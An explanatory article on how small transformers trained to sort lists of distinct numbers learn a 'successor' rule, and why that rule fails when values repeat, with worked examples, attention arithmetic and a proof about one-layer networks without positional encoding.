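# Repeated Values as a Test of What Sorting Transformers Have Learned

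## What must a sorting procedure keep track of when values repeat?

Researchers train small transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, to sort short lists of numbers because people can work out much of such a small network's procedure from its weights. In several of these studies, no number occurs twice in a list. Ordinary lists can contain repeats, and a procedure that works only without them may lack something that every textbook sorting method has. A repeated value, or tie, is therefore a simple test of what the network has learned.

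### Order and multiplicity

Any correct sort meets two conditions. The output must be in non-decreasing order, meaning that no item is smaller than the one before it, and it must be the same multiset as the input. A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but the number of copies of each value, called its multiplicity, does. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) uses these two conditions to specify all the sorting algorithms it surveys, calling them *sorted* and *perm* respectively.

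*Multiset*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations on machine-checked proof, defines a multiset as a function from values to natural numbers that gives the number of copies of each value. Two lists hold the same items when these counts match for every value. In the chapter's example, insertion sort turns the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 into 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9, keeping both 1s, both 3s and all three 5s.

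A shorter list is enough to pull the conditions apart. Take the input [5, 3, 5], with one 3 and two 5s, and three candidate outputs:

| Candidate output | Non-decreasing? | Copies of 3 | Copies of 5 | Same multiset as the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5] | yes | 1 | 1 | no |
| [3, 3, 5] | yes | 2 | 1 | no |
| [3, 5, 5] | yes | 1 | 2 | yes |

All three are in order, so only the multiset condition distinguishes them. The output [3, 5] is missing a 5, which a length check would catch. The error in [3, 3, 5] is harder to detect because the output has the right length and the same distinct values as the input. A check has to count the copies of each value to reject it.

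When no value in the input repeats, there is no need to count how often each value occurs. Drămnesc, Jebelean and Stratulat (2026) point out in *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* that for lists without repeats, it is enough to check that every value in either list also occurs in the other. Strictly, the output must also be free of repeats or have the right length, since [3, 3, 5] has the same members as the input [3, 5]. If the length is right, checking membership is enough for an input of n different values, because they must fill n places and so each appears exactly once. It is not enough for [5, 3, 5], where two values fill three places and membership doesn't determine which value appears twice.

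### Three textbook invariants

Textbook methods meet the multiset condition by design, as we can see from their invariants. An invariant is a statement that stays true at every step of a procedure and implies that the procedure is correct. Furia and colleagues explain that proving an invariant means showing that it holds when the loop starts and that each pass through the loop preserves it. It then still holds when the loop stops.

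**Selection sort** repeatedly takes the smallest remaining item and appends it to the output. Its invariant is an equation between multisets:

output so far + items remaining = input

At the start, the output is empty and the remainder holds every input item. Each step moves one item from the remainder to the output, so the two together always contain the same items as the input, repeats included. When the remainder is empty, the output must therefore contain all of those items. On [5, 3, 5], the remainder shrinks from {3, 5, 5} to {5, 5}, then to {5}, then to nothing. Either 5 can go first, as long as the other stays in the remainder. To ensure the output is also in order, Furia and colleagues add two clauses: the output so far is sorted, and no remaining item is smaller than any item already in the output.

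An equation of the same form as selection sort's also holds for a version of patience sort, which repeatedly pulls a sorted sublist out of the input and merges it into the result. Drămnesc and colleagues prove that at every recursive call of their version, the result so far and the rest of the input together hold exactly the items of the final output.

**Counting sort** makes one pass over the input to tally how often each possible value occurs, instead of tracking which elements remain to be sorted. It then goes through the possible values in increasing order and writes each one as many times as it occurred. For [5, 3, 5], the tally is one 3, two 5s, and zero for every other value. The invariant is that after the procedure finishes with a value v, the output contains as many copies of each value up to v as the input does, and no larger values. While writing copies of a value, the procedure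 must also track how many it has written so that it stops at the right number. The method suits inputs from a small, fixed range because it needs a tally for every value in that range.

**Sorting by rank** computes where each item belongs. Prasad (2014), in *SORTING BY RANKING*, defines an item's rank as the number of smaller items, and each item goes to the slot with that number, counting from zero. If all the values are distinct, each item gets its own slot. But in [5, 3, 5] the ranks are 1, 0 and 1, so both 5s go to slot 1 and slot 2 stays empty. Prasad fixes this by also counting equal items that come earlier in the list, which makes the ranks 1, 0 and 2. A rule like this, which gives equal values a definite order, is called a tie-break. It ensures that n items have n different ranks from 0 to n − 1, so they fill every slot and no copy is lost.

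A procedure can also work from positions to items, computing the k-th smallest element directly from each output position k without using the last value written. This order-statistic rule handles ties correctly as long as "k-th smallest" counts copies, so that the second and third smallest elements of [5, 3, 5] are both 5.

### Two rules that agree until a value repeats

Selection sort follows the rule "write the smallest item not yet written". The successor rule is very similar, but says to write the smallest value greater than the last one written. Following it requires only the list and the last value written, not a remainder, a tally or ranks. Trained sorting transformers appear to come close to following the successor rule.

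A short induction shows that the two rules always give the same output on lists without repeated values. Let the input in sorted order be x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. At the first step there is no last value, so the successor rule treats the start marker as smaller than every number, and both rules write x₁. Now suppose that both rules have written x₁ to xₖ. The items not yet written and the values greater than xₖ are both xₖ₊₁ to xₙ, so both rules choose the minimum, xₖ₊₁. This holds for any list length and any distinct numbers, so no set of such lists, however large, can distinguish exact implementations of the two rules by their outputs.

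The two rules differ when a value repeats, so that xₖ₊₁ = xₖ for some k. After outputting xₖ, the selection rule outputs it again because a copy remains, but the successor rule skips the copy because it only considers values greater than xₖ. On [3, 5, 3], both rules output 3 first, then the selection rule outputs the second 3 and the successor rule outputs 5. On [5, 3, 5], both output 3 and then 5, after which the selection rule outputs the second 5 and the successor rule outputs nothing because no value in the list exceeds 5. The successor rule therefore produces the sorted set of values instead of the sorted multiset that the task requires. On the textbook's eleven digits, it outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, omitting one 1, one 3 and two 5s.

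When all the values in a list are distinct, the last value written determines what remains. If it was 5, only the values larger than 5 are left. When values repeat, the last value is not enough. In sorting [5, 3, 5], the last value written is 5 both after [3, 5], when one 5 remains, and after [3, 5, 5], when none does. The procedure also needs the number of copies of the current value already in the output. If the input contains more copies than that, the procedure writes the same value again. Otherwise, it moves on to the next larger value.

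### How the task reaches a transformer

A transformer operates on a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) uses sequences made up of an unsorted list, a separator token and the same list sorted, such as 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8. The numbers run from 0 to 50, so the vocabulary has 52 tokens including the separator. No number repeats within a list. The standard list has ten numbers, and the standard network has one layer with two attention heads.

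The network predicts one token at a time, using only the current token and those before it. At the separator it should predict the smallest number, at that number it should predict the next one, and so on. The training loss ignores predictions made before the separator. During training, the sorted half of the sequence is always correct, so the network learns each step from correct preceding tokens. When it sorts a new list, each prediction is added to the sequence used for the next one, so an early mistake remains in the input for later predictions.

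In this format, the list with a tie becomes 5, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 5. The last prediction is the difficult one. The current token is then the 5 that the network has just written, and the sequence holds three 5s, two from the input and one from the output. To get the right answer, the network has to tell the input 5s from the output 5 and compare how many there are of each.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. (This "value" is a vector, and has nothing to do with the numbers in the list.) To work out its result at the current position, the head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every available token. These products, divided by a constant, are the attention scores s₁, s₂ and so on. The softmax function turns scores into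 weights:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these weights. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Before rounding, the weights always add up to one, so raising one token's weight leaves less for the others. If one token's score is far enough above the rest, that token gets nearly all the weight, and the output is almost a copy of its value vector.

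Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a head by two matrices, one that governs where attention goes and one that governs what it carries. In the sorting network, Urdshals and Urdshals multiply these out with the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns vectors back into scores for the next token. Each head then comes down to two square tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

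- The query-key circuit, `W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ`, decides how strongly one token attends to another. The entry in row 3, column 5 is the score that a current token 3 gives to a 5 somewhere in the sequence.
- The output-value circuit, `W_E W_V W_O W_U`, decides how an attended token changes the prediction. Large entries on the diagonal mean that attending to a 5 makes 5 more likely as the next token.

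A query-key table that favours numbers slightly above the current one, together with an output-value table that copies, comes close to the successor rule.

Neither table records a token's position, so the row for 5 is the same whether that 5 came from the input or the output, and the two 5s in the input share a column. A separate component, the positional encoding, adds information to each token about its place in the sequence. This gives the two 5s different vectors, and a network needs some such difference to break ties by position. Larger transformers stack several attention layers, each followed by a feed-forward layer, which is a small network that transforms each position separately.

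*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language in which "select" and "aggregate" operations correspond to attention and elementwise operations correspond to feed-forward layers. A RASP program for a task therefore describes a transformer that performs it. Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, turns such programs into transformer weights. Its simplest sorting program, `sort_unique`, ranks each token by the number of smaller tokens, so it works only on lists without duplicates.

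## What rule does a transformer learn from lists of distinct numbers?

People wrote Tracr's `sort_unique` by hand, but networks that learn to sort from examples tend to learn something close to the successor rule. Selection sort and the successor rule give the same output on every list of distinct numbers, so accuracy on these lists can't distinguish them. The evidence has to come from inside the networks, where several groups have now looked.

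### Reading the rule from the weights

The smallest and clearest example comes from a machine-learning bootcamp in January 2023, where Qi and Zhong trained several tiny sorting networks, one of them only on lists without repeats. That network had one attention layer with one head, no feed-forward layer and about 15,000 parameters, and it was trained to sort ten distinct integers between 0 and 14. Only 3,003 different sets of ten numbers can be drawn from that range, so they tested every set, though not every ordering of it, and the network sorted every list they tested.

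The weights suggest that the network learned a rule. Its perfect score alone can't show this, because the task is so small that training probably covered every set, and the network could have memorized the answers. In the query-key table, numbers larger than the current one have high scores, roughly in order of closeness, and smaller ones have very low scores. In the output-value table, the largest entries lie on the diagonal, so the head copies the number it attends to. Together these produce the successor rule, which Qi and Zhong describe as a short procedure: start from the last number written, use attention to ignore everything that is not larger, and output the smallest number left.

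The network has information about position but barely uses it. A number's position in the input has almost no effect on its score. The output position adds a mild preference for larger numbers towards the end, but this is too weak to change the pattern. This counts against the order-statistic rule, which depends on the output position.

The learned table departs from the successor rule in one respect: a current number q gives a higher score to another q than to numbers six or more above it. Ten distinct numbers out of fifteen leave only five out, so the next number is never more than six above the current one, and the wrong scores at distances of seven or more cause no errors. The wrong scores at a distance of exactly six could matter, but only nine of the 3,003 sets contain such a gap. One of them is 0 followed by 6 to 14, and an ordering of that set gave the highest loss of any input. The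 network still sorted all nine, and Qi and Zhong suggest this is most likely because it had seen them in training. The network therefore learned the successor rule only over the distances that are common in its training lists.

Callum McDougall proposed a larger sorting network as a challenge in 2023 and then analysed how it works. Urdshals and Urdshals took it as their standard two-head network. They report that McDougall found the same roles for the query-key and output-value circuits. Memorisation is a much less plausible explanation for this network, because there are about 12.8 billion sets of ten distinct numbers between 0 and 50, and Urdshals and Urdshals trained on 150,000 lists.

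Urdshals and Urdshals followed the two circuits through training. The network learns to sort within roughly the first hundred steps, while the copying diagonal starts to form. At first both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers, but later each head copies its own blocks of neighbouring numbers. When they trained the same network on lists with closer numbers, where the average gap between neighbours in sorted order was 2.2 instead of 4.7, one head developed a negative diagonal, so that attending to a number made it less likely as the next output. They call this copy-suppression, and found that it adjusts the output of the copying head and makes the network more confident. Both arrangements still rely on copying the next larger number.

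### The rule as one line of code

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn*, approached sorting from the other side, by asking how short a program for it could be. They wrote their programs in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP meant to cover what transformers learn easily. It has no loops, works with small whole numbers and allows only simple operations on positions, such as comparing two of them or moving to the next. The sorting program is a single call:

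`kqv(x, x, x, gt, reduction='min')`

The comment beside it reads "min token in context that is > current token". The function `kqv` imitates an attention layer. Its first three arguments are the keys, queries and values, and here all three are the tokens themselves. The test `gt`, for "greater than", selects every token so far that is larger than the current one. The last argument makes `kqv` return the smallest of those.

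Here is the program run on the list 7, 2, 9, 4, with one call per output. The separator's value must be lower than every number in the list, so we use −1.

| Current token | Larger tokens in the context | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (separator) | 7, 2, 9, 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 7, 9, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7, 9 | 7 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | none | none |

When the current token is 7, the context also contains the 2, 4 and 7 that the program has already written, but the test excludes them because none is larger than 7. In the last row no token passes the test, so the call as written would return its default value, 0, and a complete sorter needs some other way to stop.

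A single attention head can carry out this line. Zhou and colleagues give a construction for finding the largest selected value, and changing a sign makes it find the smallest. If there are V possible tokens and the current token is q, the head gives token k the score

score = 2V × [k > q] − k

where [k > q] is 1 if k is larger than q and 0 otherwise. The first term lifts every larger token above all the others, and the second favours the smallest among them. With V = 100 and a current token of 4, the 7 scores 193, the 9 scores 191, the 2 scores −2 and the 4 scores −4. If the weights multiply these scores by a large enough constant, softmax gives almost all the attention to the 7. Written out as a table, the scores have the same triangular shape that Qi and Zhong found in their trained network.

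Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and 16 heads per layer on lists drawn without replacement from 100 tokens. List lengths ran from one up to a maximum that varied between experiments. They then tested the networks on lists of 50 numbers and counted an answer as correct only if the whole output was right. Networks whose maximum training length was 35 or more did well, judging by the median of 20 runs.

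This shows that the networks learned something that also works on longer lists, as the one-line program does. It does not identify the rule, since selection sort would work on longer lists just as well. Zhou and colleagues did not inspect the sorting networks' weights. They use their theory to predict behaviour and say explicitly that they do not claim the weights resemble the program.

### Recovering the program from trained networks

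Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, filled that gap with a method for extracting programs from trained transformers. They first rewrite the whole network as a program in their own variant of RASP. The rewriting is exact if simple linear operations can replace the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal vectors. This program can be millions of lines long, so they then remove every part that has little effect on the predictions. Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables and functions with standard operations, such as "attend to the same token". They count the extraction as successful if the program and the network agree on every output token for at least 90% of inputs.

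Sorting was one of their tasks, again with unique numbers. They trained on lists of up to 50 numbers from a vocabulary of 150, and tested on lists of up to 150. From a network with one layer and one head, they recovered a program of five lines:

1. Score the tokens in the context against the current one. The scores are highest for slightly larger numbers and fall off with distance.
2. Average the tokens, weighted by the attention that these scores produce.
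3. Sharpen the average, so that the number with the most weight wins.
4. Turn that number into scores for the next token.
5. Apply softmax to get the prediction.

This is a soft form of the successor rule with a way to stop. When no larger number exists, attention spreads over many tokens, and the third line converts the resulting average into an end marker. The program does not use positional information, although the network had it, which agrees with what Qi and Zhong saw.

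Huang and colleagues trained ten networks of this design from different random starting weights, and all ten generalised to the longest lists and yielded a program. After the removal step, all ten had the same structure, and there were only two versions of the final program.

No standard operation fitted the scoring table or the sharpening step, so Huang and colleagues had to interpret them by inspecting the table and sample inputs. The final program reproduced the network's full output on 90% of lists, down from 95% before the last round of simplification, so it leaves some of the network's behaviour unexplained.

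This network sorted 97.8% of the lists of up to 50 numbers correctly, and 100% of the longer ones. The longer lists were probably easier because the vocabulary has only 150 numbers. A list of more than 100 distinct numbers includes most of the vocabulary, so the next number is usually one or two above the current one. Short lists have wide gaps, which would make them harder because the scores are higher for nearby numbers. If this is right, the network's success on the longer lists is weaker evidence of a general rule than the lengths alone suggest.

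### Two ways to find the next larger number

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that networks trained on the same task can learn different mechanisms. They describe sorting as a series of "successor" queries, each for the next larger element. Both mechanisms answer these queries, so the two algorithms in the title follow the same successor rule.

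Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks with two layers, one attention head per layer and no positional encoding. In most experiments, the training lists held 16 integers sampled without replacement. The networks they compared all sorted lists of that length perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks kept their full accuracy and others dropped to about zero, with almost none in between. They call the first type single-stage and the second two-stage.

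In a single-stage network, the current number attends most strongly to the next one but also gives noticeable weight to other, larger numbers. At the training length, about 3.6 tokens each receive more than 4% of the attention. Gatmiry and colleagues think the feed-forward layers then pick the right number from these candidates.

In a two-stage network, the first attention layer appears to provide a rough upper limit, and the second searches between the current number and that limit. In a test of this, when the first layer was forced to attend to a chosen number, the second layer usually attended most to a number between the current number and the chosen one. At ordinary gaps, the second layer attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

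Two-stage networks almost perfectly sort lists longer than the training lists, but single-stage networks do not. Single-stage networks also fail on lists of the training length made up of consecutive integers in shuffled order.

The sampling helps to explain both failures. Sixteen numbers drawn from 1 to 256 have an average gap of about 15. With 128 numbers the average gap is about 2, and with all 256 every gap is exactly 1. A random list of 16 almost never consists entirely of close neighbours, so a network can reach near-zero loss without separating them reliably. Qi and Zhong's network was weakest at unusually wide gaps and single-stage networks are weakest at unusually narrow ones, and in both cases these gaps were rare in the training lists.

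Small differences in the starting weights determine which type emerges. In one experiment with a vocabulary of 128, 26% of networks became two-stage when both layers' weights started at a scale of 0.01. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. The difficulty of the task also matters. Nearly all networks were single-stage with a vocabulary of 64, and most were two-stage with 512.

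### Why training settles on this rule

Zhou and colleagues propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. On distinct lists, the successor program fits perfectly with a single call. A program that sorts any list must also count copies, so it seems unlikely to be as short. Counting copies would not improve the prediction on any training list, so under this account training does not push the network to learn it.

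The same paper lists three conditions under which a transformer should generalise to longer inputs. One transformer must be able to represent the correct next-token function at every length, and a RASP-L program must express that function. The third condition, diversity, is that no shorter program gives correct outputs on all the training inputs but incorrect outputs on other inputs.

Whether distinct-only data meet the diversity condition depends on the task. If the task is to sort distinct lists of any length, the successor program is always correct, so it is not a counterexample. But if the task is to sort any list, the data violate the condition, because the successor program is right on every training list and wrong when a value repeats.

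An experiment on addition shows how much this kind of gap can matter. Zhou and colleagues first trained networks on sums of randomly chosen numbers, and few of these sums needed a long chain of carries. The training examples included hints marking the digit positions and gave the answer in its usual order. The networks failed on longer sums that had the longest possible chains. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the sampling to make long chains common in training, the networks began to solve such sums. The gap in the sorting data is wider because lists of distinct numbers never contain ties, while random sums do occasionally contain a long chain of carries.

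Urdshals and Urdshals found a preference for simplicity by a different measure. Their estimate of the network's complexity fell as the two heads divided the range of numbers between them. This happened even without weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights that researchers often credit with producing simpler solutions.

The shortest-program idea is a rough guide, because nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program for a given dataset, and program length only approximates what is easy for a transformer. The results of Gatmiry and colleagues also complicate the idea. In the experiment with equal starting scales, about three quarters of the networks learned a solution that failed on longer lists, even though a one-line program exists that works at every length.

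This may be partly because they trained on a single list length. Zhou and colleagues saw no generalisation to longer sequences in a counting task when all the training sequences had the same length. But training on a single length cannot fully explain the result, since the two-stage networks did generalise from one length. The shortest-program argument therefore predicts what a network will leave out better than it predicts which mechanism the network will use. Neither mechanism described by Gatmiry and colleagues counts copies.

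## Why does that rule fail when a value repeats?

On the list [3, 5, 5, 8], the successor rule begins correctly with 3 and 5. The second 5 should come next, but the rule allows only values greater than the last one written, so it gives 8 instead. It then can't fill the fourth place, because nothing in the list is greater than 8.

### Dropped copies and endless copies

The output in the fourth place depends on how a network treats the end of a list. The one-line RASP-L program would return its default value, 0. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted produces an end marker when no larger number exists, so it would stop early and leave [3, 5, 8]. Other networks have no end marker. Qi and Zhong, for example, used lists of exactly ten numbers and ignored the network's prediction after the tenth. In a sorted list of distinct numbers the largest comes last, so the prediction after it never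 counted towards the training loss. Training therefore gave the network no guidance on what to write after the largest number when a place is still free.

The network still outputs a value, because attention weights always add up to one. If most of the weight falls on the 8s and the head copies what it attends to, the output is [3, 5, 8, 8]. Detecting the missing 5 and the extra 8 requires counting the copies of each value.

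Changing "greater than" to "at least" looks like an easy repair, but the result is worse:

| Place | Correct output | Rule with "greater than" | Rule with "at least" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | no larger value | 3 |

With "at least", the rule writes the first number, 3, forever. The 3 in the input stays in the context after the rule has written it, and 3 is at least 3, so the rule picks it again. The same would happen with a list of distinct numbers. Given the correct start, 3 and 5, the rule would write the second 5 correctly but then keep writing 5 forever.

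Using a different comparison can't fix a rule that relies only on the last value written and the set of values in the list. Those two inputs are the same after the first 5 as after the second, but the correct next number differs.

### What attention does with several copies

Every copy of a value in the context takes part in the softmax, so an attention head has access to more than the set of values, and the missing count might come from there. We can see how much of it does by considering a network without positional encoding, where every 5 starts out as the same vector and so has the same key and value vectors. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) proves a matching result for queries. In a layer where every token can attend to every other, two tokens with the same content and the same positional encoding get identical attention outputs.

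Suppose the current token gives each 5 a score of s, and there are m of them. Their joint contribution to the softmax is

m × exp(s) = exp(s + log m)

where log is the natural logarithm. The m copies therefore act exactly like a single 5 whose score is higher by log m. Two copies add 0.69 to the score, and eight copies add 2.08.

*Token Merging* (2022) uses this identity in the other direction. It speeds up image transformers by merging similar tokens, but a merged token would get too little attention if it counted only once. To correct this, the method adds the logarithm of the number of merged image patches to the token's attention score. In one network trained on labelled images, the correction raised accuracy from 82.15% to 83.51%. A network pretrained on images with many patches removed did slightly better without it.

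The number of copies affects attention, but softmax turns counts into proportions. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that without positional encoding or causal masking (which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens), attention preserves only the ratio of the tokens, so the sequences 10 and 1100 have the same representation.

In the sorting format, a network can avoid this loss because the separator occurs exactly once. If a head attends equally to every token and the 5s together receive four times the separator's weight, there are four 5s. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-layer transformer that counts how often its current token occurs in the context. This works if the token vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. With fewer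 dimensions, the paper's alternative construction needs a feed-forward layer whose width grows with the length of the context.

The trouble is that this is the wrong count. A head without positional information cannot separate the input 5s from the output 5s, so it can at best recover the total:

5s in the context = 5s in the input + 5s already written

To decide whether to write another 5, a network needs the difference between those two numbers.

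For a head that simply copies what it attends to, the total even changes in the wrong direction. On the list [5, 5, 8], the context holds three 5s after the network writes the first 5 and four after it writes the second. The next number should be 5 at three copies and 8 at four, but each extra 5 increases the weight on 5 and reduces the weight on 8. The current token is a 5 both times, so its direct contribution to the prediction stays the same and cannot reverse this change. If the head writes 8 at four copies, it also writes 8 at three and drops the second 5. If it writes 5 at three copies, it keeps writing 5 and never reaches the 8. A single copying head without positions must therefore fail in one of the two ways shown in the table.

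### How many copies outweigh the next number

Copies can also cause a mistake about a value that does not repeat. Gatmiry and colleagues derive the condition. Let the correct token have score a₁, and let n copies of a competing value each have score a₂. The correct token gets more attention than all the copies together only if

exp(a₁) > n × exp(a₂), or equivalently a₁ − a₂ > log n

The difference a₁ − a₂ is the score margin. The margin that the head needs therefore grows with the number of copies of the competitor. If no other token gets noticeable weight, the correct token's share of the attention is exp(a₁ − a₂) / (exp(a₁ − a₂) + n). For a margin of 2, this gives:

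| Copies of the competitor | Margin needed (log n) | Correct token's share at a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.48 |

Suppose the network is sorting a list of one 3, one 4 and eight 5s, and has just written the 3. The 4 has the highest score of any single token, by a margin of 2, but it gets less than half of the attention because softmax gives weight to each of the eight 5s, and those weights add up. A head that copies in proportion to attention then writes 5 and skips the 4. The successor rule doesn't make this mistake when it compares values exactly.

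Lists of distinct numbers give a network no practice with this. Every number that remains to be written occurs exactly once in the context, so log n is zero for every larger competitor, and any positive margin keeps the next number ahead. The margins in trained networks need not be large. In single-stage networks, which sort without their second attention layer, several numbers each receive more than 4% of the attention. The leader can have at most 96%, which is 24 times as much as a competitor with 4%, so its score is at most about 3.2 higher. At most about 24 extra copies of the competitor would close that gap.

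The condition applies to attention, not directly to the output. Gatmiry and colleagues saw single-stage networks predict the right number even when another received the most attention, so the later layers can correct some errors. A network can also meet the condition by scaling up its attention scores. If the scores of neighbouring values differ by 5, a competing value needs about 148 copies to receive as much attention. Sharper attention can therefore fix this kind of error, but it doesn't help with the dropped second 5, where the rule itself gives the wrong target.

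Gatmiry and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the margin separately from the problem of keeping count. They trained the same two-layer design to find the minimum of a list, this time sampling numbers with replacement so that values could repeat. The minimum is the same however many times it appears, so a network can find it without counting copies. Any extra difficulty with duplicates must then have another cause.

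The training lists held 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 4,096, so by calculation only about 3% of them contained a repeated value. The range was wide because finding a minimum is easier than sorting, and with smaller ranges few networks used their second layer. The scale of the starting weights was chosen so that single-stage and two-stage solutions appeared about equally often.

Two-stage networks, which need both attention layers, handled duplicates better, while single-stage networks did better on lists with many values close to the minimum. Gatmiry and colleagues report the difference on duplicates without figures. They hypothesize that the log n condition explains this difference, with the second layer helping to produce the larger margins.

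The single-stage networks did better overall on longer lists, the reverse of what happened in sorting. Duplicates become more common as lists grow, and about 87% of lists of 128 numbers from this range contain one. Most are harmless, because copies matter only when their value's score is close to the minimum's. Crowding near the minimum seems to have caused problems more often. The experiment therefore supports the idea that duplicates strain attention, but it gives little evidence of how often this would cause sorting errors.

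### A proof for one layer without positions

Gatmiry and colleagues also state that a single attention layer without positional encodings cannot sort lists with duplicates, because it must keep track of how many copies of each value to output. They give no proof, but two short contexts are enough for one:

| Context | 5s in the input | 5s written | Total 5s | 8s | Separators | Correct next token |
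|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 5 8 SEP 5 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 5 5 8 SEP 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Both contexts contain the same six tokens and end in a 5. In the first, the network has written both 5s and should move on to the next value. In the second, it has written only one of three 5s and should write another 5.

Let q be the current token and let c(v) be the number of times token v occurs in the context, counting the separator as a token. Write s(q, v) for the score that q gives to v, and u(v) for the value vector of v. Grouping identical tokens, the output of a head is

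Σ c(v) exp(s(q, v)) u(v) / Σ c(v) exp(s(q, v))

where both sums run over the vocabulary. The order of the tokens does not appear in this formula. The output depends only on the current token and the counts, and both are the same in the two contexts. This holds for every head, however many there are. The feed-forward layer then works on the last position alone, using the head outputs and the current token's own vector, so its result is the same too. The network must therefore make the same prediction in both contexts, and at least one of the two is wrong.

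The network has to reach the first context to sort [5, 5, 8] and the second to sort [5, 5, 5, 8], so it fails on at least one of these lists, whatever its weights. Sampling from its predictions does not help much. The probabilities of 5 and 8 add up to at most one, so the average probability of the correct token over the two contexts is at most one half.

*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains the general fact behind the proof. In a one-layer network of this kind, changing the order of the input can change the outputs at intermediate positions, because the causal mask hides later tokens. The last position has access to every token, and rearranging the earlier ones doesn't change its output.

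The same conflict arises for other lists made of copies of 5 followed by one 8. Suppose a list has m copies of 5. When the network has written all m, the context contains 2m copies of 5, and the next token should be 8. With a list of m + 1 copies, the context also contains 2m copies after the network has written m − 1 of them, but the next token should be 5. So for m ≥ 2, the network can sort at most one of these two lists. The same comparison with longer lists shows that a network that sorts the list with m copies must fail on every list with m + 1 to 2m − 1 copies. Of the eight lists with one to eight copies, it can therefore sort at most four, for example those with one, two, four and eight.

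### What the proof needs, and two ways round it

The proof holds for any number of heads, any size of feed-forward layer and any weights. It assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a real computer rounds as it adds the terms in order. Two orderings can therefore give results that differ in their last digits, but a network could not sensibly use that difference to choose between 5 and 8. The proof also requires the input and output to share a vocabulary. If output numbers had their own tokens, the two contexts would contain different tokens and the proof would not apply.

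The proof also requires the network to sort lists of different lengths. The first list has three numbers and the second has four. If every list had exactly three, a context of six tokens, including the separator, would contain two written numbers. Nothing in the context is smaller than 5 and the last number written is a 5, so both written numbers are 5s. The input therefore has two 5s, both already written, and the next number must be 8. The same reasoning works for any fixed length, because the counts and the current token determine how many copies remain.

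At a fixed length, one layer without positions could therefore sort repeats in principle, if its token vectors were wide enough and its feed-forward layer were large enough to compute the answer from the counts. A single copying head still could not, because the earlier argument about [5, 5, 8] used only one list and so applies at a fixed length too. Qi and Zhong's network, for instance, has 56 dimensions for 15 numbers, but no feed-forward layer to compute the answer.

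Positional encoding removes the obstacle at variable lengths. The separator is the fourth token in the first context and the fifth in the second, so a head that attends to it can determine the input's length. The counts then determine the answer, as before. Positions can also break ties. Lindner and colleagues, for example, add a small multiple of each token's position to its key to make duplicates distinct. But a network with positional information may not use it. Qi and Zhong point out that position could refine the successor rule to handle duplicates, but add that their transformers did not seem to be moving toward this refinement.

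The type of encoding also matters. Some encodings change only the queries and keys, so every 5 still has the same value vector. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a fixed beginning followed by n copies of one token. If the effect of position on the scores is bounded, the share of attention on the beginning shrinks towards zero as n grows. The output then approaches an average of identical value vectors, which is the output for a single copy on its own. Such an encoding can separate two 5s from three, but in the first layer the effect of one more copy fades as the run gets longer.

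The proof does not apply to a model with two attention layers, even without positional encoding. Irie attributes this to the causal mask, which makes a different part of the context available to each position. In the sorting format, only the written 5s have the separator among their earlier tokens, so the first layer can mark them. The second layer then receives two unmarked and two marked 5s in the first context, but three unmarked and one marked in the second. Awasthi and Gupta (2023) build a two-layer sorter on this principle in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*.

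*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) shows that in a long enough run of one token, rounding makes the internal states at successive positions identical, so one more copy leaves the prediction unchanged. Each added layer can delay this but not prevent it. For a short list with two or three 5s, it matters more whether a network trained only on distinct numbers uses its second layer to mark written copies at all.

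Gatmiry and colleagues examined how the second layer's scores in a two-stage network depend on what each token picked up in the first layer. The scores depended heavily on what the current token had picked up and hardly at all on what the attended token had picked up. The mark that separates a written 5 from an input 5 would be on the attended token, so it seems not to affect where these networks, all trained on lists of distinct values, attend. The mark could still affect the prediction through the value vectors.

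### Derived, but not yet measured

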